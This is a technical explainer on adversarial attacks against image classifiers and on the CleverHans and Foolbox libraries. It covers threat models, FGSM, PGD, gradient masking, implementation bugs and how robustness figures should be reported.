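# Open-source adversarial attack libraries and reproducible robustness evaluation

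## Why a robustness figure depends on the attack that produced it

An adversarial attack library is shared, usually open-source code that searches for small changes to an input which make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after a change to the pixels that no human would notice. Researchers use these libraries mostly to test defences, which are models trained or altered to resist such changes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists the four most-used Python libraries as Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and torchattacks.

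The result of a robustness test is usually a single percentage, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This percentage depends on the attack as well as the model. A strong defence and a badly run attack can each produce the same figure, so a reader cannot tell from the figure alone which one was responsible.

### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

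An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a model produces a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) gave an early formulation of the search for such examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier assigns label $l$ to $x+r$ and every pixel of $x+r$ keeps a legal value. Solving this exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated the solution. Their attack was targeted because it aimed at one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

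The limits come from a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows and how far it may change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that every defence needs one, even a defence with no security purpose, because otherwise no experiment could contradict its claims. Evaluations usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and typically works by sending inputs and reading outputs. The paper defaults to the white-box case on the old cryptographic principle that security should not rely on keeping the design secret. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a defence's claims. If a defence is claimed to resist changes of L2 norm up to 1.5, breaking it with another kind of change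 is worth knowing about but does not refute that claim.

"How far" needs a ruler, and the field mostly uses the Lp norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

$$\lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$, the Lp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. L0, by convention, counts how many pixels changed. A change of (0.1, −0.05, 0) to a three-pixel image has L0 of 2, L2 of about 0.112 and L∞ of 0.1.

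The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. (Some papers keep pixels on the 0 to 255 scale and write the same budget as ε = 8, which can cause confusion when comparing results.) The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same, and what counts as small depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset after L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 unrecognisable. Researchers in this field don't think Lp norms capture human perception or the options of a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues still defend using them, arguing that they are precise and that a model that fails under them will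 almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Robust accuracy at budget ε can now be stated exactly. It is the share of test inputs $x$, with true label $y$, for which

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x+\delta$ must also be a valid image. The difficulty is all in the word "every".

### Why a failed search proves little

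One adversarial example is enough to show that an input is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the model and measuring the change. Showing that the input is robust requires ruling out every change within the perturbation budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, those changes fill a region in 3,072 dimensions. An attack that finds no adversarial example has ruled out only the points it tested.

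If an evaluator counts as robust every input on which the attack failed, the count includes all the truly robust inputs, plus those where an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. This holds only if the attack is run correctly, since code that exceeds the perturbation budget will count invalid adversarial examples as successes. Running several different attacks tightens the bound, because an input then counts as robust only if all of them fail on it.

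Random testing cannot replace a directed search because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A mathematical proof would settle the matter by giving a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial change. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) points out that finding the smallest change is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and existing exact methods do not scale to large, normally trained networks. Most published robustness figures are therefore based on the failure of particular attacks.

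Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, shows how loose such a bound can be. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three stronger attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, and found adversarial examples for 100% of images on the distilled networks, which the earlier attacks had mostly missed.

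### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

Most attacks climb the loss, the quantity that training pushes down and that is large when the model is wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does it in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient gives the direction, brighter or darker, that raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction, whatever the gradient's size.

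Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude method works. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM drove a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9%. For a linear two-class model, no other change within the L∞ budget does more damage. For a deep network, FGSM only estimates the most damaging change from the slope at a single point.

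Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks at the slope again after each one. The version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point inside the budget around $x$. The slope at $x$ itself can be misleading, and repeated runs from new starting points ("restarts") explore more of the region.
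2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each pixel by a step size α along its sign.
3. Project back into the budget. For L∞ this means resetting any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
4. Clip every pixel to the valid range, normally 0 to 1, since otherwise the result is not an image. Then return to step 2 until the steps run out.

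As a formula, with $\Pi$ standing for the projection and the clipping together:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

FGSM is the special case with no random start and a single step of size ε.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and then measured its accuracy under several attacks, all with a budget of 8/255. It was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. On their MNIST network, accuracy fell from 95.6% under FGSM to 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each network was the same in every measurement, so the differences came from the attacks.

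There is some reason to think that robustness figures eventually level off as attacks get stronger. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss will not do much better than PGD. The clustering is decent evidence for this in networks whose gradients behave well, but many defences break that condition.

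### A fixed budget or the smallest change

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which maximise the model's error within a given ε and either succeed or fail on each input. A minimum-norm attack, such as the earlier one by Szegedy and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and its result is the size of that change.

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) is an example of the second kind. At each step it treats the classifier as linear around the current point. The distance to a linear decision boundary is the gap between the two class scores divided by the size of the gradient of that gap. The gradient's size is measured in the dual norm, which is L1 when the change is measured in L∞, and L2 when it is measured in L2. FAB moves to the nearest such boundary, with a bias towards the original image to keep it from drifting too far away. Whenever it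 reaches an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there, which lets it find smaller and smaller changes.

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every ε. The evaluator counts how many of the distances found exceed a given budget, whereas PGD has to be rerun for each budget. Some evaluators report the typical distance itself, the measure Foolbox's developers designed the library to compute. Like figures from other attacks, minimum-norm figures can overstate robustness but not understate it, because the distance found can never be smaller than the true minimum. Croce and Hein report that the attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated that minimum.

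### Masked gradients and how attackers get around them

Gradient masking is a property of a model or its code that makes gradients useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's raw class scores by a large constant changes no decisions, so every adversarial example survives. But the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero on correctly classified inputs, leaving PGD without a useful direction. FAB is unaffected because the constant cancels in its distance formula. Training can also produce masking unintentionally. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied an ImageNet model trained on single-step adversarial examples and found that the loss curved so sharply near the data that a single gradient was a poor guide. A white-box single-step attack produced 26.6% errors on this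 model, while examples computed on a different, undefended model produced 36.3%. A white-box attack that made good use of its access to the model should have caused at least as many errors as the transferred examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

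Some defences mask gradients with a component that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string changes only in jumps, so the slope between them is zero. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real component on the forward pass, when the model computes its answer, and substitutes the gradient of a smooth approximation on the backward pass, when the attack computes its direction. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaces each jump with a ramp. For a filter that cleans up an image, the identity function often suffices because the filter's output is close to its input. Thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against its designers' own attack, but 0% against BPDA. Combined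 with adversarial training, it kept 80% against the designers' attack but 30% against BPDA, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Other defences draw random numbers each time they classify. A gradient computed under one draw may point the wrong way under the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages gradients over the model's randomness. At each step the attack runs the model $n$ times on the same input, with fresh random numbers each time, and moves along the mean of the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that it collects:

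$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}.$$

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye et al., 2017) introduced Expectation over Transformation (EoT) to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The method applies directly to randomised defences. One of the nine ICLR defences resized and padded each image at random, and its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. EoT only samples from that range, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

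BPDA and EoT are both used in adaptive attacks, which somebody designs for a particular defence after its design is final and with full knowledge of it. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses a toy cipher to explain why evaluations need such attacks. If a code shifts each letter by 13 places and the known attack shifts it back by 13, changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but adds no security. Similarly, a defence may survive existing attacks only because their settings don't suit it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen later defences, nearly all of which came with some adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. The defences' designers had often reused an adaptive attack made for another defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot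 be automated, which limits what any library can do by itself.

### A worked example

An attack can also fail on a model that masks nothing. Take a linear classifier with three inputs and weights (3, −1, 2), which answers "yes" when

$$s(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.5$$

is positive. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.9, and "yes" is the correct answer. That 0.9 is the margin, the amount of score an attacker has to remove.

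Within an L∞ budget ε, the most damaging change lowers the first input by ε, raises the second by ε and lowers the third by ε. It costs the classifier $3\varepsilon + \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon = 6\varepsilon$ of score, where 6 is the L1 norm of the weights. The margin runs out at

$$\varepsilon = 0.9 / 6 = 0.15.$$

An adversarial example therefore exists for any budget above 0.15. With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves the input directly to (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), which the classifier scores at −0.3 and misclassifies.

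Suppose the evaluator now runs PGD with the same budget of 0.2, taking ten steps of size 0.01 from the input itself. Every step goes in the right direction, but ten steps cover at most 0.1, half the budget. The run stops at (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) with a score of 0.3 and the answer still "yes". The evaluator records "robust at ε = 0.2", which is false even though the gradient was correct and the code had no bug.

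A random start helps only modestly. A run that starts at a uniformly random point within the budget is close enough to the boundary to succeed about 18% of the time. Ten restarts raise the chance of at least one success to about 87% but take ten times the computation, whereas a single run of sixteen steps from the original input would be certain to succeed.

A published robustness figure can be too high because the attack ran for too few steps. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan et al., 2018) introduced a method that trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy, and reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, the best result at the time. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom et al., 2018) reran the original evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy dropped significantly.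 When Engstrom and colleagues used their own standard PGD attack with up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The training had made the attack slower to converge without making the network any more robust.

An attack needs enough steps to cross the budget, but that alone does not make its robustness figure reliable. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach and colleagues (2018) tested a related defence on MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01, the same settings that Mądry and colleagues had used there at a budget of 0.3. Those steps could cover a total distance of 0.4, yet the model kept 70.6% accuracy. An attack with more steps, larger steps and more restarts reduced accuracy to 5.0%. Settings that suit one model, including a library's defaults, can therefore give misleading results on another.

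### Sanity checks on the attack

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues turn this experience into tests that an evaluator can run on an attack before trusting its results. The group includes people behind the main libraries: Wieland Brendel and Jonas Rauber of Tübingen, who developed Foolbox, and Nicolas Papernot of CleverHans. They warn that passing every test does not prove that a defence works, and that completely ineffective defences probably exist that would pass them all. Pintor and colleagues, who later automated the detection of several kinds of failed attack, give the same warning about their tool. The checks can still catch results that are impossible, or nearly so, for a working attack.

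An iterative attack can do whatever a single-step attack does and then keep improving, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck, or its steps are so large that it keeps overshooting. Plotting the loss after each step usually shows which problem it is.

Every change allowed at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.2, so a model's true accuracy under attack cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist at the larger budget.

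An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, because it can replace the image with one that the classifier labels differently. Such an image exists for any classifier that outputs more than one label. If an unbounded attack succeeds on only 90% of inputs, the remaining 10% are failures of the attack rather than evidence of robustness.

Accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5 or more can be no better than chance. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey rectangle. The classifier must give that rectangle one label, which is right a tenth of the time if there are ten equally common classes. Checking a reported figure against this limit requires no access to the model. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that exceeded the limit, reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing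 with FGSM alone.

The ten-step run on the linear classifier passes one of these checks and fails two. A larger budget does not make the defender look better, because the run stops after 0.1 whatever the budget is, but a success rate that never changes should itself raise suspicion. The run fails the other two checks because FGSM succeeds where PGD does not, and PGD still fails after the evaluator removes the budget. The guidelines also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. With twenty steps of 0.01, PGD covers the full 0.2, the score falls to −0.3, and the classifier mislabels the input that had looked robust.

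## CleverHans: the first shared reference implementation

A researcher who writes an attack from scratch can choose the wrong settings or make a mistake in the code. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot started CleverHans, a Python library, in 2016 to address the coding mistakes. In *About*, a note on their blog, they describe it as an open-source library for benchmarking how vulnerable models are to adversarial examples.

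The library's technical report explains why researchers needed shared code. Suppose two groups each test their own defence with their own version of PGD, and one defence scores 60% and the other 40%. The first defence may be more robust, or its designers may have written a weaker PGD. A reference implementation is a version of an attack's code that people check other versions against. If both groups run it with the same settings, a difference in the code can no longer explain the gap. Researchers later found faulty attacks in another evaluation platform, DeepSec, by comparing them with CleverHans.

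The code repository dates to 15 September 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects. The repository began under OpenAI's GitHub account and then moved to the account of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. The two founders made about half of the 2,476 recorded changes, and Nicholas Carlini made the next most. Jonas Rauber of Foolbox also contributed.

The library is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the social cues of the people around him. He failed when he could not see their faces. In the README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the developers compare him to models that score very well on test data resembling their training data and poorly on anything else.

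### Attacks inside a TensorFlow graph

Until version 4, CleverHans ran on the first generation of TensorFlow, in which a program describes a computation as a graph of operations and only afterwards runs numbers through it. Following the documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module*, an evaluation went roughly like this:

1. Wrap the network in the library's `Model` class, so that every attack can get the network's outputs in the same way.
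2. Create an attack object, such as `ProjectedGradientDescent`, from the wrapped model and a TensorFlow session.
3. Call the object's `generate` method with a symbolic input and settings such as ε. The method returns a tensor, here a node in the graph that stands for the adversarial examples. No image has gone through the model yet.
4. Run the graph on real test images and measure the model's accuracy on what comes out.

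Since the attack and the model formed one graph, TensorFlow could derive the gradients automatically, and a developer could place an attack inside a training loop. But the attack covered only what the user had put inside the `Model`. If a defence filters each image before classifying it, and the user leaves the filter out of the `Model`, the attack computes gradients for a different system. When someone on the CleverHans developer mailing list asked about preprocessing in October 2018, the advice was to put it in the model's forward pass.

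An attack also needs a label to push the model's prediction away from or towards. In CleverHans 2.1.0, a user could supply true labels as `y` for an untargeted attack or the desired wrong labels as `y_target` for a targeted one. Supplying both raised an error. If the user supplied neither, the attack used the model's own prediction as the label and pushed away from it. This default is harmless when the model classifies an image correctly, but when the model is already wrong, the attack pushes away from the wrong label and may produce the correct one. An evaluator who counts correct answers afterwards will then overestimate the model's robustness.

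One CleverHans class ran both the Basic Iterative Method of Kurakin and colleagues, which repeats FGSM, and the PGD of Mądry and colleagues, which adds a random start. Both used the library's FGSM code for their individual steps, so a mistake there could affect all three attacks. The library's PGD also returned the last point it reached even if an earlier one had fooled the model, a fault that Pintor and colleagues later found in other libraries too.

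Another class held Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, a minimum-norm attack that looks for the change δ with the lowest value of

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \, g(x+\delta),$$

where $g$ is a penalty that stays positive until the model errs. A larger constant $c$ puts more weight on causing an error and less on keeping the change small, so the attack has to search for a good value. By default the library tried five values of $c$ with up to 1,000 steps each. That is up to 5,000 steps per image, compared with one for FGSM.

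Carlini and Wagner's penalty uses the raw class scores, known as logits, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, a lead of 20 in raw score corresponds to a probability of about 0.999999998, where the slope is about two billionths. An attack that receives probabilities where it expects logits can therefore lose most of its gradient without any error message. CleverHans 3.0.0 made attacks handle logits and probabilities consistently, according to release notes republished by Safety CLI, a package-security service.

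The same notes list EAD, an attack that mixes the L1 and L2 norms, and SPSA, which needs no gradients and arrived in version 2.1.0. Version 3.0.0 added a fast spatial attack, which moves an image instead of altering individual pixels. Support for defences was more limited and consisted mainly of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Version 3.0.0 also added certification code by Raghunathan and colleagues, which computes a guaranteed bound on robustness, but the developers still described their support for defences as partial.

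### Reporting rules and version numbers

Shared code helps the reader of a paper only if the paper says how its authors ran it. The CleverHans developers ask users to report four things, in the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces:

- a numbered release of the library, as opposed to whatever code was on GitHub that day
- the latest release, or the same release as an earlier publication if the paper compares itself with one
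- the attack method
- every setting that affects how the attack behaves

Their model sentence gives version 4.0.0, the `FastGradientMethod` attack, a max-norm ε of 0.3 and a test accuracy of 71.3%.

This is nearly enough for someone else to repeat the measurement, but it is a poor reason to believe that the model resists 71.3% of attacks. `FastGradientMethod` is the single-step FGSM, so a paper could follow all of these rules and still report a figure that is far too high. The rules make it easier to compare papers and spot a weak attack, but the evaluator still has to choose a strong one.

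CleverHans follows semantic versioning, in which the first part of the version number rises when a release breaks code written for the previous one. Version 3.0.0, which Papernot was preparing in November 2018, was such a release. The developers also warned that many attacks had become stronger, and that nobody should compare results from 2.x with results from 3.x.

A newer defence that kept 50% accuracy under version 3.0.0 may well be better than an older one that kept 60% under version 2.1.0, since it faced stronger attacks. Testing the newer defence with version 2.1.0 would make the comparison fair, as the reporting rules recommend, but both scores would then come from attacks that the developers have since improved. The best option is to run version 3.0.0 on both models, which requires the older model to be available.

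Semantic versioning was also more useful to programmers than to people comparing robustness figures. Version 3.0.1 changed only the last digit, which by convention signals a bug fix, but the bugs were in PGD's ε argument and in the threshold at which SPSA stopped early. If PGD misapplies ε, it may test a different threat model from the one in the paper, and if SPSA stops at the wrong moment, it can miss adversarial examples. The release notes give no figures for either effect, so anyone reading a paper that cites CleverHans 3.0.0 has reason to rerun those two attacks.

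### Version 4: separate code for each framework

By version 3.0.0 the library had also gained plotting tools, datasets, a collection of models and training modules. The developers cut back in version 4. A README from the transition, preserved in a copy of CleverHans, describes a return to the library's initial principle of providing reference attacks. They dropped TensorFlow 1 and wrote separate attack code for PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX, giving priority to PyTorch.

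Because these frameworks can run each operation immediately, an attack became an ordinary function that takes a model, some images and a few settings and returns altered images, rather than an object that adds nodes to a graph. In CleverHans' MNIST tutorial for TensorFlow 2, for example, a single line calls PGD with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. The same settings made the logit-pairing model of Mosbach and colleagues look more robust than it was, and anyone who copies the line to test a new defence could be misled in the same way.

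Because the code is separate, one attack can exist in three versions, and a correction to one does not reach the others. A user of the PyTorch PGD in CleverHans found that it failed on models with double-precision numbers, and traced the problem to the PyTorch FGSM file. A user of the TensorFlow 2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reported that it could not process several images at once and took about 45 seconds for each. At that speed, attacking the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take more than five days, so users would be strongly tempted to test only a few.

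Separate code also weakened the reporting rules. "PGD from CleverHans 3.1.0" normally meant the TensorFlow code, but "PGD from CleverHans 4.0.0" could mean any of three implementations. The developers' model sentence does not include the framework, which readers need to identify the implementation.

### Errors in the attacks

Bugs that let an attack run normally but do the wrong thing are more dangerous than crashes or slow code, which waste time but rarely lead to wrong numbers in a paper. The CleverHans issue tracker has examples of such bugs, with very different consequences.

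The first concerns SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by trying small changes. It draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, moves the image a small distance $h$ along $v$ and then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x+hv) - L(x-hv)}{2h} \, v.$$

A contributor writing the PyTorch version of SPSA noticed that the TensorFlow code multiplied by $hv$ where the formula has $v$. With the default $h$ of 0.01, every gradient estimate was 100 times too small. The discussion, titled *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*, shows that the TensorFlow 2 copy had inherited the error. The PyTorch version used the correct formula.

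The error turned out to have almost no effect on results, because SPSA passes its gradient estimates to Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradients by a running measure of their size. Shrinking every gradient by a factor of 100 shrinks both quantities equally, so the steps stay practically the same. With plain gradient steps, the same error would have made each step a hundredth of its intended length, and many models would have looked robust because the attack had hardly moved. The contributor found the error by writing the attack a second time, which is a small argument for keeping separate implementations.

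CleverHans's TensorFlow 2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack has a more harmful error. A user found that the code ignores the `targeted` setting and runs a targeted attack whenever labels are supplied. An evaluator who asks for an untargeted attack and supplies the true labels, as the old interface allowed, therefore gets an attack that targets the correct answer. If the model already classifies an image correctly, the attack's goal is already met, and the model appears to withstand it. The user suggested two fixes but gave no measurements. The size of the resulting error would depend on the model, and an undefended network could in principle keep all of its normal accuracy under this attack.

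Users sometimes disagreed about what the correct code was. In *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, one user pointed out that the Mądry group's own software rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each PGD step, and could find no such rescaling in CleverHans. This hardly matters for L∞ attacks, because taking the sign already discards the gradient's size, but it can matter a lot for L2 attacks. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.001, a rescaled step has length 0.1 and an unrescaled one has length 0.0001.

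Another contributor replied that rescaling departs from the strict definition of projected gradient descent, and that an evaluator could get the same effect with a different step size for each image. This is true in principle, but evaluators normally choose one step size for the whole test set. The contributor also thought that the papers cited in the code covered only the L∞ case. If so, the L2 version had no published specification to match. Both users asked Papernot to settle the question, but the discussion closed without a decision from him.

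### Maintenance in 2026

The latest release is still 4.0.0. DepScope, a service that tracks software packages, dates it to 24 July 2021 and listed nothing newer in May 2026. The repository's last recorded change was on 10 April 2024, and the project scored 0 out of 10 for maintenance in an automated check that Ecosyste.ms published in August 2025. The README still includes a promise of continual development, and the owners have not formally archived the project, but nobody appears to be maintaining it. The listed test setup uses Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, both long out of date.

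Papernot's group at the University of Toronto is named the CleverHans Lab after the library, but has moved on to other subjects. Its *Our mission* page features a paper on AI agents and computer worms as its latest research. People still install the library about 200 times a week, by DepScope's count, and get the 2021 code. Several fixes were never merged. A month after the last change to the repository, its *Pull requests* list of proposed changes awaiting approval still included two fixes for Carlini and Wagner's attack in TensorFlow 2. One, from October 2021, would have let the attack process images in batches.

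## Foolbox: measuring the smallest change that fools a model

CleverHans gave evaluators shared attack code but left them to choose an attack and its settings. Foolbox, a Python library that Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen released in 2017, automated part of that choice. Its attacks search for the smallest change that fools a model, so the user doesn't have to limit the size of the change in advance, and they tune some of their own settings. Two of the developers had just shown that a failed attack can easily make a network look robust when it isn't.

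### A defence with no gradient

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) proposed training networks so that their units saturate. A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and it is saturated when that value is very close to 0 or 1. The paper reported state-of-the-art results on MNIST against gradient-based attacks without training the networks on adversarial examples.

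Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained a small network of this kind. It classified 97.2% of normal test images correctly, and 96.6% after FGSM. Without the saturation penalty, the same network's accuracy after FGSM fell to 2.5%. But more than 98% of the entries in the saturated network's gradients were exactly zero, and for 97.9% of the images every entry was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM had returned the original image for nearly all of the test set.

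The zero gradients came from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid unit with an input of 20 has an output that rounds to exactly 1 and a computed slope of exactly 0. Dividing the input by four still gives an output of 0.993, but the slope becomes 0.0066, which an attack can use. Brendel and Bethge similarly reduced the factor that multiplies each unit's input, used the resulting gradient to create images, and tested them on the original network. Its accuracy dropped to 1.7%. A similar fix reduced the accuracy of a network that used ReLU units instead from 98.0% to 8.4%.

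They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. But they concluded that the published evidence did not distinguish a robust network from one that only appeared robust because of a numerical artifact.

### Five parts of an attack

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, complained that the code for most published attacks was either missing or tied to one machine learning framework. Different versions of the same attack also varied in too many details to compare. They split the search for an adversarial example into five parts, each with a fixed interface:

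- The model takes an input and returns predictions and, where possible, gradients. Foolbox could wrap models from PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, Theano, Lasagne and MXNet.
- The criterion defines what counts as adversarial. The default is any wrong label. Others require one particular wrong label, or require the right label to drop out of the model's top few guesses.
- The distance measures the size of the change, for example as L∞, L0 or mean squared error. Foolbox scales pixel values to their legal range, so a model that takes pixels from 0 to 255 gets the same distances as one that takes them from 0 to 1.
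- The attack is the search algorithm itself.
- The adversarial object stores the original input, its label, and the smallest adversarial change found so far.

The parts are separate, so an evaluator can change one and keep the rest. For example, a composite model takes its predictions from one network and its gradients from another, which is enough to run BPDA.

The adversarial object keeps the smallest successful perturbation found so far, whereas CleverHans's PGD could return a last point that had failed. A second attack can start from the same object and try to find a smaller perturbation. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, a copy of the release notes, version 1.1.0 added checks that a returned image really was adversarial, even when an attack malfunctioned. Version 1.4.0 began storing the model's output as well, because floating-point rounding can change an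 otherwise deterministic model's prediction between runs when an image is very close to a decision boundary, which is where minimum-norm attacks end up.

Foolbox was the second attack library and the first to work across frameworks. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) concede in *Foolbox Native* that the original sacrificed speed to achieve this. Attacks could not process images in batches until version 2, and the developers rewrote the whole library for version 3.

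### The smallest change over many attacks

Foolbox's measure of robustness, which goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, is the average size of the smallest adversarial change:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(x_i), \qquad \rho(x) = \min_{\delta}\, d(x,\, x+\delta) \ \text{ such that } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial.}$$

Here $d$ is the chosen distance and $N$ is the number of test images. The formula does not include ε. A larger $R$ means an attacker typically has to change an image more to fool the model.

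Because an attack can only overestimate $\rho$, Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change they find for each image.

The same reasoning explains why the attacks tune their own settings. Foolbox's FGSM computes the gradient once and then searches for the smallest ε that works. Its iterative attacks try different step sizes, which would have fixed the ten-step run in the earlier linear classifier example. More complicated attacks tune only some of their settings, to save computation. Tuning can't help FGSM on a saturated network, because the gradient is zero and the input therefore doesn't change at any step size.

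Here is an invented example with three attacks on four images. Each number is the L2 size of the smallest adversarial change that the attack found.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Attack B | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Attack C | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Smallest per image | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

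Attack C has the best average but doesn't find the smallest change for any image. An evaluator who reported only the strongest single attack would put the model's robustness at 1.5, although the results in the table show it is at most 0.9.

The gap is just as large for robust accuracy. With an L2 budget of 1.3, attack A fools the model on images 1 and 3, attack B on images 2 and 4, and attack C on none. The best single attack leaves 50% accuracy, but running all three on every image leaves 0%.

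CleverHans later added a feature for this calculation. Goodfellow (2018) called it attack bundling in *New CleverHans Feature* and pointed out that reporting only the best single attack can understate the worst-case error rate by almost 100 percentage points. For example, if 100 attacks each fool the model on a different 1% of the images, each attack has a 1% error rate, but the worst-case error rate is 100%.

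### Reporting rules and version numbers

The Foolbox developers ask users to report six things:

- the version of Foolbox
- the set of input images
- the set of attacks
- any setting that differs from the default
- the criterion
- the distance

CleverHans's reporting rules did not include the images, the criterion or the distance. The set of attacks matters more here than in a fixed-budget test with PGD, because the result is the smallest change found by any attack in the set.

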